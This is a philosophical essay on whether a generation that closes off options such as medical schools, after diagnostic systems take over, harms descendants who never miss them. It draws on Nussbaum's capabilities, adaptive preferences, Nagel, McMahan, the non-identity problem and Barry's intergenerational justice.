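A legal right to do something does not guarantee the capability to do it. In many countries women may legally vote but risk violence if they leave the house, and Nussbaum says they lack the capability to vote. She also distinguishes a person's inborn potential from her developed ability and from the circumstances that let her use it. Joan had the inborn potential to learn diagnosis, but she never developed the ability and would have no patients if she did, so a law permitting her to practise would make no difference.

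In Nussbaum's view, a person who lacks a capability on her list has a claim even if she does not mind. Sen makes the same point about nourishment, saying that the failure to get enough "is itself important", whether or not it leaves the person dissatisfied. Nussbaum does not need to deny premise (3) to hold this view, because she offers the list for political purposes and not as a complete account of a good life. She could leave open whether Joan's life goes worse for lack of a capability and still say that we have a reason, for Joan's sake, to secure it. That contradicts premise (5), on which the only reasons of this kind are reasons to avoid harm. Nussbaum also does not have to compare Joan's life with the one Joan would otherwise have had, because the threshold is the same either way.

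Sen has refused to endorse a list of capabilities, apparently out of respect for democratic deliberation, and thinks people should settle for themselves which ones matter most. Nussbaum replies that freedom in general is too vague a goal, because some freedoms are bad, such as the freedom to pollute, and others are trivial. Sen's position has a further difficulty across generations, because the people who close an option can't deliberate with those who grow up without it. If each generation settles the matter for itself, the delegating society will probably decide that it never needed doctors.

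### Who is she to say?

Any such list may seem paternalist, and Nussbaum concedes that hers contains things many women have not wanted for themselves. She replies that governments should secure capabilities and leave people free to use them or not. The American Amish, for example, do not vote because they think it wrong to take part in political life, but they can support everyone's right to vote. She sets aside distorted preferences only when she justifies the list. Once people have the capabilities, they may act on any preferences, however foolish, provided they do not harm others.

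Others suspect that the list is parochial. Nussbaum says she revised it after discussions with academics from many cultures and with women's groups. She had given little weight to property rights until Indian women convinced her that owning land mattered to them. She also points out that Jawaharlal Nehru, later India's first prime minister, did not think it insulting to say that oppression shapes what people want. While imprisoned by the British, he wrote that most Indians had accepted their place as servants in their own country, and he made this part of his case against British rule.

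The entry on other species in Nussbaum's list shows both the openness of her method and its limits. Scandinavian participants insisted that no life without a relationship to other species could be truly human, while some South Asian participants disliked animals and thought such concern a romantic luxury when people were suffering. Nussbaum still believes the entry belongs on the list, but she admits that there is no consensus and that people used to nature can get used to living without it, and vice versa. This preference therefore fits Elster's account of adaptive preferences better than the others do, which makes her list harder to use as an argument against replacing real trees with plastic ones.

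Terlazzo (2014) argues in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences* that letting people decline a capability does not show them enough respect. Suppose a man concludes, after careful thought, that one item on Nussbaum's list of capabilities has no value in his life. A state that endorses the list as an account of what makes life human would still let him live as he likes, but it would treat him as mistaken about his own good. Nussbaum later presented the list as something that people with different ideas of a good life could all accept for political purposes. Terlazzo replies that Nussbaum continued to describe lives with these capabilities as "fully human", which is the claim the man rejects.

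The complaint is weaker when the people concerned are not yet born. People can keep a medical school open because some of their successors might want to study medicine, without believing that a life without medicine is less than human. People who close the school run a greater risk of deciding for others, because successors who disagree will have nowhere to enrol.

### Did the women want better all along?

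Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, thinks Nussbaum has misdescribed her own cases. Baber distinguishes a desire (a felt yearning) from a preference (a disposition to choose one thing over another given all the relevant information). Vasanti put up with beatings because she preferred them to homelessness, which she believed was her only alternative. She left when it turned out that her own family would take her back. Jayamma would take a better job if someone offered one. The women in Andhra Pradesh did not yearn for clean water, but it is hard to believe they preferred dirty water, and they demanded better conditions once they learned these were possible.

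Baber contrasts these women with people whose preferences really did change, the hostages in a 1973 Stockholm bank robbery, who grew attached to their captors and defended them after being freed. One hostage later said that her values had changed. Nussbaum reports nothing like this. Baber also cites surveys in which the share of Nigerian women who said that a husband may beat his wife fell from 44 per cent in 2003 to 21 per cent in 2013. Researchers found that schooling and household wealth were the most consistent predictors of rejecting the practice. Baber suggests that many of the women who accepted it were describing the local rules because they knew of no others, though it is also possible that schooling changed what they valued.

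She defends utilitarianism, but her account doesn't support the view that closing unmissed options is harmless. On her definition, people can prefer something that has never occurred to them. Someone who takes up Spanish because she has never heard of Sanskrit may still prefer Sanskrit, if she would have chosen it had she known about it. Likewise, Joan may prefer practising medicine to the life she leads, and premise (2) is then false of her even though she feels no lack. Zwarthoed's definition avoids this result because it requires an actual judgement and an actual desire, so defenders of the objection have good reason to insist on that definition.

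Baber and Nussbaum agree about clean water because almost anyone who knew the facts would choose it. They disagree about people who would know the facts and still decline. If Joan would turn medicine down after learning all about it, Baber has to say that the closing did not make her worse off as far as medicine goes, while Nussbaum would say that any capability Joan is owed is still owed to her. We also can't easily find out what Joan would do, because she will never have the chance to show her preference by acting, as the women of Andhra Pradesh did.

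Serene Khader, in *Adaptation and Women's Empowerment* (2011), accepts that some preferences are adaptive but denies that they damage the whole self. A woman may accept too little food and still bargain shrewdly, judge her neighbours well and know her worth in other parts of her life. Khader therefore thinks outsiders who want to help should reason with her and not treat her as someone who can't choose. For Khader, a preference is inappropriately adaptive if it conflicts with basic flourishing, if it formed in conditions unfavourable to flourishing, and if the person would probably change it under better conditions. Her account is openly perfectionist, meaning that it relies on a view of what is good for people whether or not they want it. Terlazzo objects to it for the same reasons as to Nussbaum's.

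Joan would probably not meet Khader's definition, because a person can flourish without being able to diagnose illness. But a defender of the objection can't conclude that her contentment is sound just because she is thoughtful, confident and articulate. The women Khader describes are often all of these things too, and a person can have these qualities and still have been denied something.

Elizabeth Barnes raises a different worry in her work on disability, including *The Minority Body* (2016). Many disabled people say they value their lives as they are and that being disabled does not make them worse off. Other people often dismiss this as an adaptive preference. Barnes argues that they can do so only by assuming that disability is bad for people, which is the point in dispute. The same reasoning would allow us to dismiss gay people who are glad to be gay, on the ground that they have adapted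 to a hard life.

Nussbaum's partial answer is that what keeps a wheelchair user from getting around is the lack of ramps and accessible buses. She notes that wheelchair racers finish marathons faster than runners. On this view, a disabled woman can be entirely right that her life is good and still be owed a ramp. Barnes's warning still applies to people who think that Joan must be deluded. Joan is an authority on the life she has, but her testimony is worth less about a life she has never led, whereas people who became disabled as adults can compare two lives they know.

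### A direct test with poor people in Germany

Sen's claim that people adapt to deprivation is partly empirical, and Andrew Clark, Conchita D'Ambrosio and Simone Ghislandi tested it in *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data* (2016). They used data from 1985 to 2012 on almost 54,000 people in a German survey that asks the same people every year how satisfied they are with their lives. They could therefore compare a person's answers before she became poor with her answers in each later year of poverty. If people adapt, satisfaction should fall when poverty begins and then recover while it lasts.

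Clark and his colleagues found that satisfaction fell when people became poor, and fell further the poorer they were. It did not recover noticeably over the years, and they could not find any cause of becoming poor that explained why people failed to adapt.

This is good evidence against the idea that people get used to anything. It also suggests that Sen's point does not hold for all deprived people, since the Germans in the survey went on reporting that their lives were worse. But these people had fallen into poverty and could remember something better. They also lived in a rich country, surrounded by people who were not poor, and were short of money for things they needed every day. The village women in Andhra Pradesh had no better past to remember, and neither did Joan. The study supports the claim that closing an option can hurt the people who live through it for as long as they live,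 as it hurt Joan's great-grandmother. It doesn't show how those born afterwards will feel. Nussbaum's interviews bear more directly on that question, though they are only a handful of stories.

### What generations owe each other

Neither Sen nor Nussbaum applied the capability approach systematically to future generations. The political theorist Edward Page did so in *Intergenerational Justice of What* (2007), where he considered whether we should compare the shares of different generations in terms of welfare, resources or capabilities, with climate change as his test case.

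Page rejects welfare, which he defines as the satisfaction of desires, as a measure of justice, partly because of the "adaptive desires problem". Earlier generations shape the desires of later ones through schooling and culture, and later generations may also adjust to a damaged environment without anybody intending it. They might learn to enjoy a hotter, wetter climate and become contented victims of it. If we measure justice by welfare, we will find nothing unjust in what happened to them.

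Measuring resources, such as income or the productive capacity that Barry wanted each generation to pass on, avoids this problem, because a person's share does not depend on what she wants. But two people with the same resources can lead very different lives if one of them is ill. Page considers counting people's talents and health as resources too, but finds that this leaves a loophole. A generation could ruin the climate and still meet its duty by altering its descendants' genes so that they coped well in the ruined world. Teaching people to want only what will be left is an easier way of doing much the same thing.

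Page concludes that we should measure capabilities. Earlier generations should not make it impossible for later ones to have an adequate level of them (Nussbaum's version) or an equal level (Sen's). On this view, climate change is unjust even if its victims are content, because it threatens life, health and bodily integrity. Page finds Nussbaum's capability concerning other species controversial and too focused on our relations with animals. He would rather add a capability to live in an environment free from dangerous changes.

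On this view, parts of the delegating society fall fairly clearly short of what people are owed. Joan's cousin may have a vote, but he thinks of laws as coming from the system, and nobody alive can draft one or explain how a draft could have been different. If so, he can hardly participate effectively in the choices that govern his life. His contentment doesn't settle the matter, just as it doesn't for women who accept that politics is not for them. Earlier generations owed the society some people who could write laws and teach others to follow the process. The material side of the same entry requires work in which people use their judgement, so it also matters what jobs remain after medicine, law and teaching have gone.

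Practical reason is harder to assess. Joan can think critically about her life and make plans, and she knows that human doctors once existed. Losing one profession does not take that capability away from her. Her practical reason might fall below the threshold if the systems also came to choose people's careers and nobody practised making such decisions, but the case as described does not include this.

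Closing the medical schools would, by itself, pass Nussbaum's test, because her list protects health, which the diagnostic systems provide, but doesn't mention any particular profession. She and Page therefore reject the argument that unmissed options don't matter, but not its conclusion about medicine. The inhabitants of the Plastic Trees World plainly lack the capability concerning other species, but Nussbaum is least confident about that entry on her list.

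Sen's equal level requires comparing everything Joan can do with everything her great-grandmother could do, which is hard because Joan has lost medicine and may have gained pursuits nobody had thought of in her great-grandmother's day. Unless one person has every capability that the other has, it is unclear who is worse off. Page calls this the indexing problem and illustrates it with two friends, one prone to depression and the other with a learning disorder. Nussbaum's threshold partly avoids the problem, since we can see that both friends fall short of it without deciding who falls further. Sen has no threshold and has declined to rank capabilities, so he can say that Joan's contentment doesn't show that she has as much as her great-grandmother had, but he can't say whether she has less.

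## Whether something a person never missed can still be a loss to her

Nussbaum could leave open whether Joan's life goes worse without medicine, because she was asking what Joan is owed. The objection, however, is about harm. According to premise (3), closing an option harms a person only if it leaves one of her wants unsatisfied or makes her feel worse. Whether that is true depends on what makes a life go well and on what we compare the life with.

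Hedonists hold that only pleasure and pain count, so a life goes better the more enjoyable it is to live. On an actual-desire theory, a life goes better the more a person gets what she in fact wants, whether or not it pleases her. An informed-desire theory, such as Harsanyi's, counts instead the wants she would have if she knew the relevant facts and thought clearly. Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for a person even if she neither wants nor enjoys them.

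The objection uses a counterfactual test of harm, so the question is whether Joan would have been better off if the medical schools had stayed open. We assume for now that she would have been born either way.

Premise (3) sounds like something a hedonist would accept, but "makes her feel worse" is ambiguous. It can mean that the closing gives Joan bad feelings, such as regret or boredom, or that she feels less good than she would have with the schools open. Hedonists who judge harm by counterfactual comparison have to mean the second. If her days are pleasant but would otherwise have been delightful, she has lost something, although nothing about her life bothers her.

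Premise (2) establishes only that Joan does not miss medicine. It doesn't settle how happy she would have been as a doctor, so the closing may still have harmed her by a hedonist's standard. If a defender insists that only bad feelings count, premise (3) is false on the hedonist's own theory, which counts pleasures too.

### Joan's life in two worlds

In the hypothetical narrow world, which is the delegating society, medical schools have closed and people no longer practise law or teach. In the wide world, people still practise medicine and law, and teach.

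| | Narrow world | Wide world |
|---|---|---|
| Joan's felt happiness, averaged over her life (0 to 10) | 8 | 7 |
| Share of her wants satisfied | 90% (9 of 10) | 80% (12 of 15) |
| Valued activities open to her | 12 | 20 |

Joan has the same ten wants in the wide world as in the narrow one, and satisfies nine of them in each. In the wide world, she also has five wants about medicine, law and teaching, and satisfies three of those. She becomes a doctor there, and is a little less happy because she works too many nights and loses patients she was fond of.

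A hedonist concludes that the closing did Joan good, because 8 is more than 7. Under the actual-desire theory, the answer depends on how we count. The narrow world is better for her if we count the share of her wants that are satisfied, but the wide world is better if we count the number satisfied, since 12 is more than 9.

Both ways of counting have awkward consequences. If only the share of satisfied wants matters, we could give Joan a perfect life by leaving her with a single want and satisfying it. If the number matters, we could improve her life by giving her wants just to satisfy them. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined someone who makes you an addict and then supplies the drug every morning for life. The drug gives no pleasure, but each day you would strongly want it and get it. Few people would think that this improved their lives. Premise (3) avoids this problem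 by counting only unsatisfied wants as harms. Joan has one of those in the narrow world and three in the wide one, so by this method the narrow world is better for her. But a person with no wants at all could then be harmed only through her feelings.

For an informed-desire theorist, the table is incomplete because it doesn't show what Joan would want if she knew what medicine, law and teaching were like. If she would have all fifteen wants, the narrow world satisfies 60 per cent of them (nine) and the wide world 80 per cent, so the closing harmed her. If she would still want none of these professions, only her original ten wants count. Each world satisfies nine of those, so she lost nothing. Her actual contentment, without knowing what these professions are like, is compatible with either result.

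The bottom row lists 20 open activities in the wide world and 12 in the narrow one. On an objective-list theory, this difference alone shows that the wide world is better for Joan only if having options is itself good for a person, apart from what she does with them. Lists of this kind usually include what people achieve, know and share with others, and Joan cannot do twenty things seriously in one lifetime. If she became an excellent cellist in the narrow world, she might achieve as much there as she would have achieved in medicine.

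If Joan would have thrived in medicine, with an average happiness of 9 instead of 7 in the wide world, the hedonist has to conclude that the closing harmed her. Yet everything in the narrow column stays the same. Joan still rates her life at 8, satisfies nine wants out of ten and has no regrets. No survey of the delegating society could detect the difference, because the two cases differ only in how her life would have gone in the wide world.

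The defender's best answer is that people settle at much the same level of happiness whatever their options, so the figures would probably be something like 8 and 8. On average, people in the delegating society rate their lives as highly as their great-grandparents did, which is some evidence for this. But the closing might make life a little better for everyone who would have failed the examinations and much worse for a few people with a gift for medicine, without changing the average. So equal averages cannot establish premise (4), that the closing harms none of the successors.

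### The contented infant

A more radical criticism of premise (3) is that some things are bad for a person even if they make no difference to her feelings. Thomas Nagel's *Death* (1970) discusses this possibility because many people doubt that death can be bad for the person who dies, since she will not be there to mind it. Nagel traces this doubt to the common idea that what you don't know can't hurt you. If that were true, a man whose friends betrayed him and laughed at him behind his back would suffer no misfortune as long as he never found out.

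Someone who thinks only felt harms are harms can reply that betrayal is bad because people suffer when they discover it. Nagel thought instead that we are unhappy to learn of a betrayal because it is bad to be betrayed. If it were not bad, our unhappiness would make little sense.

Nagel's main example is an intelligent man whose brain injury leaves him with the mind of a contented infant. A custodian satisfies all the desires he still has. Most people would regard this as a terrible misfortune, above all for the man himself, although he does not mind it. Yet he is in much the same condition as when he was three months old, when nobody pitied him. Nagel argues that we have to consider who the man was and who he could have been by now, as well as how he is. On this view, good and bad fortune belong to a person "identified by his history and his possibilities", and we often cannot tell from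 a person's condition at one moment whether she has suffered a misfortune.

The case refutes premise (3) if the premise counts only present wants and bad feelings. It does less damage to the theories of well-being behind the premise. A desire theorist can say that the injury frustrated the man's earlier desire to keep his mind. A hedonist can say that he would have enjoyed adult life more without the injury. But this answer fails if he was a gloomy adult who would have stayed gloomy, since he may now be happier than he would have been. Most people would still think that the injury harmed him, and if they are right, hedonism is false.

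Neither reply applies directly to Joan. She never wanted to practise medicine, so the closing didn't frustrate any desire she already had. Nagel's example may be so disturbing because the person in it falls from a better condition into a worse one, which did not happen to Joan.

Nagel was unsure how far his account extended. He thought that if unrealised possibilities can be misfortunes, we have to set some limit on how possible they must be. Blindness is no misfortune for a mole, and he thought it would be none for a man if human beings were naturally blind. A defender of the objection can say that the absence of medicine is normal in the delegating society, so Joan is like the mole. But Nagel also argued that normality doesn't settle such questions. If everyone inevitably died after six months of agony, the agony would be just as bad, and he asked why a deprivation should be any different.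 He concluded that death at eighty may be a tragedy that befalls nearly everyone.

He also pointed out that people, unlike moles, know what they stand to lose, because life has made them familiar with it. Joan is like the mole in this respect, since she has never practised medicine. But a mole could not see however we raised it, while Joan could have learned to diagnose illness with a teacher, so she is closer to a child with healthy eyes who grows up in the dark.

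### People who never had the capacity

How much does it matter that Joan never had what her great-grandmother lost? In *Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan answered in detail a similar question about people born with severe cognitive impairments. He acknowledged that his conclusions would be painful to their families. He distinguished a creature's well-being from its fortune, his term for how well it is faring by the standard appropriate to it. A dog's well-being is fairly low compared with most people's, but it may be flourishing as a dog.

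To find the right standard for judging misfortune, McMahan imagined three people who all end up with about the well-being of a contented dog. One is Bertrand Russell, the philosopher and mathematician, after a severe stroke. Another was never very bright before his stroke, and the third has been severely impaired from birth. McMahan thought Russell was the most unfortunate and the person impaired from birth the least, though all three now feel the same. If we compared each of them with what is normal for humans, all three would be equally unfortunate.

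McMahan considered comparing a person's well-being with the well-being that the highest capacities she has ever had would make possible. This explains Russell's misfortune, but it implies that a baby whose brain stops developing after an injury may lose nothing, since the baby never had higher capacities. McMahan therefore included capacities that an individual was born with the potential to develop. He added that people who fail to realise their potential because they were denied an education suffer a misfortune, though losing a capacity they already had would be worse.

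Joan was born with the same potential as her great-grandmother but never developed it because nobody could teach her. On McMahan's view, she therefore resembles the child denied an education more than the person impaired from birth. Her great-grandmother, who had the capacity and lost it, was worse off than Joan, regardless of how much either of them minded. This is a serious problem for a defender who thinks the harm ends when the people who remember the option die.

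The comparison has limits, because McMahan counts someone as unfortunate only when her well-being falls significantly below what her potential would allow. A child with no schooling may fall that far below hers, while Joan has had a good education in everything except a few professions. Everybody leaves most of their potential undeveloped. Joan's great-grandmother could perhaps have been a fine cellist, but we do not pity her for choosing medicine.

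Some of McMahan's remarks about comparison with other people also favour the defender. McMahan thinks that he would be better off if he could fly but that he is not unfortunate for lacking a power that nobody has. If everyone else became much cleverer overnight, he would be unfortunate, because he identifies with them and measures himself against them. But if he lived in a small, isolated colony on a distant planet and only people on Earth became cleverer, he doubts that the colonists would think themselves unfortunate. People in the delegating society are similarly isolated from their ancestors and compare themselves with each other.

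But McMahan treats this comparative kind of misfortune as secondary, and he rejected comparing people only with what is normal in their own day. When life really was nasty, brutish and short, he argued, nearly everyone was unfortunate, and we could not say so using that comparison. The same point applies to Joan if earlier generations lowered the norm by closing off options.

Grau, in *McMahan on Speciesism and Deprivation*, replies that McMahan's framework has more room for species norms than he allows, since it already includes comparisons with others. Appealing to species norms would not help Joan's critics much, because she has all the mental capacities typical of human beings and no biological norm requires a person to be able to diagnose illness.

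McMahan admitted that he could not say exactly where potential ends. A normal infant needs years of care and teaching to develop its abilities, but we would hesitate to say that a dog has the potential for human thought merely because some future technology could enlarge its brain. If Joan has the potential to practise medicine after the last teacher has died, then perhaps Stone Age people had the potential to fly aircraft, and we would have to count them as unfortunate for living too early. This is Nagel's difficulty about how possible something must be for missing it to be a misfortune. The objection concerns a narrower question, because somebody closed the medical schools or let them close. For Joan, the relevant comparison is with what would have happened if they had not, and a country could realistically have kept its medical schools.

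### Whether the adaptation itself explains anything

We have argued about whether Joan suffered a loss without needing to ask whether her contentment is adaptive. The philosopher Dale Dorsey offers an explanation in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2017). He argues that a preference's being adaptive does not explain why satisfying it is good or bad for someone. On his view, a theory of what is good for people already determines which preferences matter, so calling a preference "adaptive" adds nothing.

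We can check this against the theories above. A hedonist asks how much Joan enjoys her life, an actual-desire theorist asks whether she gets what she wants, and neither needs to know where her wants came from. An informed-desire theorist discounts any want a person would lose if she knew the facts, whether it arose from adaptation, advertising or a mistake. An objective-list theorist who thinks practising a difficult skill is good for people will think it is good for Joan even if her indifference to medicine came from careful reflection. If Vasanti's acceptance of being beaten troubles us, these theories explain why by pointing to the beatings or to what she did not know.

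Someone who thinks that only autonomous wants contribute to well-being will disagree, because on that view a want's history matters. Dorsey could reply that such a theory discounts a want because it is not autonomous, and would also discount wants produced by hypnosis, which involve no adaptation. In any case, Joan's indifference to medicine passes Colburn's test for autonomy.

Adaptation still matters as evidence. For example, when we judge people's health by asking them about it, adaptation can make their answers unreliable. Dorsey can accept this, because unreliable answers don't change how healthy people are.

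His argument also limits how defenders of the objection can use adaptation to explain why a closed option does no harm. Adaptation can affect whether a hedonist or a desire theorist finds a loss, but only by changing the facts in the table, which are how happy Joan is and what she wants. If Joan would have been happier in the wide world, her adaptation to the narrow one is no defence.

In *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* (2017), Rosa Terlazzo argues that adaptive preferences need not be bad for the people who hold them. Transformative experiences change what people value as well as what they know, and afterwards the things they have come to prefer can be better for them than what they would once have chosen. These preferences can still be open to objection, because the change may have wronged the person as she was before it, or because the alternative might have been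 better for the person she would have become without it. Terlazzo argues that both claims hold on subjective, objective and mixed theories of well-being, though for different reasons.

If a university reopened its medical school when Joan was forty, she might be right not to enrol. Her friends, habits and ambitions all belong to the life she has, which may now be the best one available to her. But growing up without medical schools may still have been a loss, because a different upbringing might have given her other ambitions and a better life. Defenders of the objection often infer from Joan's life suiting her that the closing was no loss to her, but given Terlazzo's distinction, this does not follow.

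Joan is a harder case than someone who changes as an adult, because she never wanted medicine and so has no earlier self whom the change could have wronged. We can compare her only with the Joan who would have grown up in the wide world. Desire theorists face the problem that Elster raised about the Industrial Revolution, because each Joan would judge the two lives by wants formed in her own world. Hedonists avoid this problem because they compare enjoyment, not wants.

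### When someone else would have been born

Joan almost certainly would not have existed in the wide world, though the comparison so far has assumed that she would. If the medical schools had stayed open, her grandfather might have followed his mother into medicine and married a fellow student. Even if he had married the same woman, they would be very unlikely to have conceived a child at the same moment. Parfit held that who we are depends partly on the particular egg and sperm we came from, so a different child would have been born. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the real example of Erasmus, the European Commission's student exchange programme. The Commission found that Erasmus may have led to more than a million births, and most of those people would probably not exist if their parents had stayed at home.

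Joan would not have existed if the schools had stayed open, so their closing cannot have left her worse off than she would otherwise have been. This is the non-identity problem. The usual alternative is to compare a person's condition before and after an act, but Joan did not exist before the schools closed. Nagel made a related point about birth. A person's life can go in different ways from the same beginning, but a different beginning would produce a different person, so we cannot say that Joan was unlucky not to be born in her great-grandmother's time.

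A defender might welcome this argument, since it leads to the conclusion that closing the schools did not harm Joan without any premises about wants or feelings. To find out whether adaptation contributes anything, we need four cases.

Joan's great-grandmother was already alive when the clinic brought in the diagnostic systems, and she missed her work for the rest of her life.

Ben was two when the last medical school closed, and he grew up with no interest in medicine. McMahan gives a starker case of the same kind in a paper on wrongful life. A doctor negligently prescribes a drug to a woman in the eighth month of pregnancy, and her child is born with a moderate cognitive impairment. McMahan thinks each of us begins to exist when our brain becomes capable of consciousness, between the 20th and 28th weeks of pregnancy. If so, the doctor has injured someone who already exists. The child may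 never miss the abilities he would have had.

*Non-identity, Sufficiency and Exploitation* (Rendall 2011) describes people who would not otherwise have existed and who have every reason to regret their circumstances. In its example, a country builds nuclear weapons instead of a larger army. The weapons keep the peace for eight generations and change who meets whom, until nearly everyone in the country would not have been born without the weapons. Then a war kills two-thirds of the population, and every later generation struggles to survive in a brutish, polluted world.

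Joan completes the set. Her existence depends on the closing, and she does not miss medicine.

| | The person misses what is gone | The person does not miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Would have existed anyway | Great-grandmother: harmed | Ben: harmed if his life would have gone better |
| Would not have existed | People born after the war: not harmed | Joan: not harmed |

Counterfactual comparison gives these results if everyone's life is worth living. Ben may have suffered a harm that he never notices. In the bottom row, neither Joan nor the people born after the war are harmed, because they would not otherwise have existed. The people born after the war miss the old world bitterly, but their feelings do not affect this result.

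So a defender who uses the non-identity problem to excuse closing the schools must also excuse the ruined country. Few people are willing to do that, and most philosophers who discuss the problem look for another explanation of why leaving people such a world is wrong. Their explanations also apply to contented successors, with varying results.

### A level below which nobody should fall

One common answer is to change the definition of harm. On a threshold conception, an act harms someone if it brings her into existence below a certain level of well-being, or causes her to be below it once she exists. The full definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the conditions that she would not be in this state if the agent had not acted and that, if the agent cannot avoid causing such harm, the agent has failed to minimise it. We then ask whether Joan is as well off as she ought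 to be, and no longer need to ask how well off she would otherwise have been.

People born after the war fall below any reasonable level of well-being, so building the weapons harmed them. One objection is that they might waive their complaint, since they would rather exist than not. The Encyclopedia replies that a person can legitimately complain about an act without wishing it had never happened.

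Whether Joan falls below the level depends on how we set it and what we measure. She is far above it if we measure satisfied preferences, and also above it if we measure basic needs, since her society is well fed and healthy. By Nussbaum's list of capabilities, her cousin is below it in politics, but Joan is probably not below it for lacking medicine. Contentment settles the question only if we measure satisfied preferences.

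Some philosophers would set the level by comparing people with each other. If we compare successors with their own contemporaries, a generation in which everyone has equally few options cannot fall below the level. The Encyclopedia objects that any condition would then be acceptable so long as all future people fared equally badly. Barry's work suggests comparing successors with the generation whose decisions affect them. We can then criticise the closing of options if successors have much less than their predecessors had, but again we have to decide what to count. For example, the delegating society falls behind its great-grandparents in skilled work, although it is just as happy as they were.

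The threshold conception also misses some obvious harms. A thief who steals a rich man's new convertible clearly harms him, even though the man remains far above any plausible threshold. The Encyclopedia therefore considers a disjunctive conception, on which an act harms a person if it either leaves her worse off than she would have been or puts her below the threshold. On this conception, the closing may have harmed Ben even if he is comfortably above the threshold. It does not show that Joan was harmed, because she is above the threshold and would not otherwise have existed.

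Rendall thinks we owe future people more than the minimum needed for a decent life. He uses the philosopher Gregory Kavka's example of a couple who take a pill that makes sex more pleasurable but causes the resulting child to be born without a thumb. Pausing to swallow the pill changes which child they conceive, so this child is no worse off, and a person can live a perfectly good life without a thumb. Yet taking the pill seems wrong. Rendall argues that the parents have exploited their power over who will exist to take more than their fair share of the benefits. He compares them to a doctor who saves a patient's life but charges far too much for the operation, exploiting the patient even though the patient gains from the deal.

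This explanation does not depend on whether the child minds about the thumb. If Rendall is right, people can wrong their successors without harming them or causing them regret. Premise (5) is then false, because we have a reason to avoid such wrongs for the successors' sake. Whether closing the medical schools was wrong on this view depends on who gained. A generation that closed them to save money, and spent the savings on itself, would be rather like the couple with the pill. In the delegating society, however, the schools closed for lack of applicants, and the same change gave Joan good medical care, so it is hard to say that anyone took her share.

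### Comparing worlds instead of people

The other main response is to give up the idea that a bad choice must be bad for somebody. On an impersonal view, we should prefer the outcome that contains more of what is valuable, whoever the people in it turn out to be.

Parfit defended part of this approach by imagining a country that can afford only one of two medical programmes. One would test pregnant women for a rare condition and treat the fetuses that have it. The other would test women before they conceive, and advise carriers to take a harmless treatment and wait at least two months before conceiving. Both programmes would prevent the same disability, equally often. Cancelling the pregnancy tests would make particular children worse off than they would have been, whereas the disabled children born because the preconception tests were cancelled would not otherwise have existed. Parfit thought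 that this made no difference, and that the two programmes were equally worthwhile.

People who accept the disjunctive conception may disagree. If the disability puts a child below the threshold, cancelling either programme harms somebody, but cancelling the pregnancy tests also leaves the children worse off than they would have been. That could make cancelling the pregnancy tests the worse choice. By the same reasoning, we would have a stronger objection to closing an option for Ben than to closing it for Joan, although neither misses it.

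If Parfit is right, we can still use the table of Joan's two worlds, but the wide column now describes Clara, a different woman who would have been born instead of Joan. A hedonist compares the two lives the same way as before. The world with Joan is better if Clara would have averaged 7, and worse if Clara would have averaged 9. Joan's contentment therefore counts for a hedonist only as the 8 in her column. It is a reason to think that her life goes well, but it doesn't rule out that someone else's would have gone better.

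Adding up value in this way causes trouble when the choice also affects how many people will live. As Rendall explains, if we want the greatest total well-being, we may have to prefer an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living to a smaller one whose members live very well. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. A defender of narrow worlds could use this reasoning to argue that people who want little may need few resources, so a generation that closed options requiring many resources might leave room for many more of them. This argument does not depend on whether successors miss anything, and critics can resist it by refusing to judge outcomes by total well-being.

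The impersonal view has a drawback for critics of the objection, too. The fifth premise does not cover impersonal reasons, so someone could accept the whole objection and still think that the schools should have stayed open because a better life would have been lived. Joan need not wish that people had acted on that reason, since she would then never have existed.

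## What range of options a later generation needs

To argue for keeping the schools open for Joan's own sake, a critic has to name something she should have had. Nussbaum proposed a list of capabilities. Brian Barry thought that each generation owes its successors a range of opportunities, whatever they come to want. It is hard to say how wide that range must be. We cannot find out by asking the people who have it, because their preferences will have adapted to it.

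### From satisfied wants to opportunity

Barry concluded that we should leave later generations a range of opportunities after rejecting two alternatives. He rejected satisfying their wants because people could learn to be satisfied with plastic trees. He also considered leaving them the means to live a good life as we understand it, which, as Zwarthoed observes, relies on our judgements instead of their adapted ones. Barry rejected this because we disagree about what a good life is, and even if we agreed, he thought it would be "presumptuous – and unfair" to make the choice for people who can make it themselves. Zwarthoed attributes the unfairness to a lack of respect, because a generation that leaves the means for only one way of living ignores its successors' ability to choose, examine and revise their own idea of the good life.

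She adds that a bequest rarely forces anyone to live in a particular way. Generations that never overlap cannot teach each other values, and successors can put most of what they inherit to new uses, as when people turn churches into libraries. This is reassuring about the things we leave behind, but successors cannot find new uses for things we fail to leave them, such as an extinct warbler or a forgotten skill.

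Barry concluded that later generations should have the opportunity to live good lives by their own standards. According to the teaching outline *Brian Barry, Sustainability and Intergenerational Justice*, he thought that any such life requires food, clean water, housing, health care and education. He tied the proposal to the idea that people are responsible for what they do with an inheritance but not for what it contained. If one generation squanders its share, its members can blame only themselves, but their children can complain. Similarly, the young people who stopped applying to medical school made a choice, but Joan did not.

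Barry also wanted later generations to be able to live in a world where nature is not wholly subordinate to what consumers want. This seems to bring back our own idea of a good life. He could answer that having the opportunity to walk in the woods obliges nobody to do so, but the same is true of falconry. To explain why we should preserve woods but may let falconry die out, he needed a way to compare sets of options, and he admitted that this needed more work.

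### Two measures that fail

Barry considered two ways of measuring opportunities. One is to count them, but then a choice between brushing one's teeth before or after a shower adds as much opportunity as a choice of career. Amartya Sen pointed out that, by this measure, someone choosing among three options she regards as bad, terrible and disastrous has exactly as much opportunity as someone choosing among three she regards as good, excellent and incomparably excellent. Counting also ignores how much the options differ, so the delegating society would score far higher if it replaced medicine, law and teaching with three hundred kinds of puzzle.

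The other measure values a set of options by the one the person prefers. Joan likes the cello best, so by this measure she loses nothing if medicine and law are removed from a set that also contains music. This is the same as measuring preference satisfaction. It also gives us no reason to leave anyone more than one option, as long as that option is the one she would choose.

We do not know what later generations will prefer, and this seems to be a reason to leave them several options. Suppose we can leave someone either music alone or both music and medicine, and she is equally likely to prefer either one. The one she prefers will be worth 10 to her and the other 4. With both available, she is sure of 10. With only music, she gets 10 or 4, which averages 7. Keeping medicine therefore adds 3 on average, even though she may never use it.

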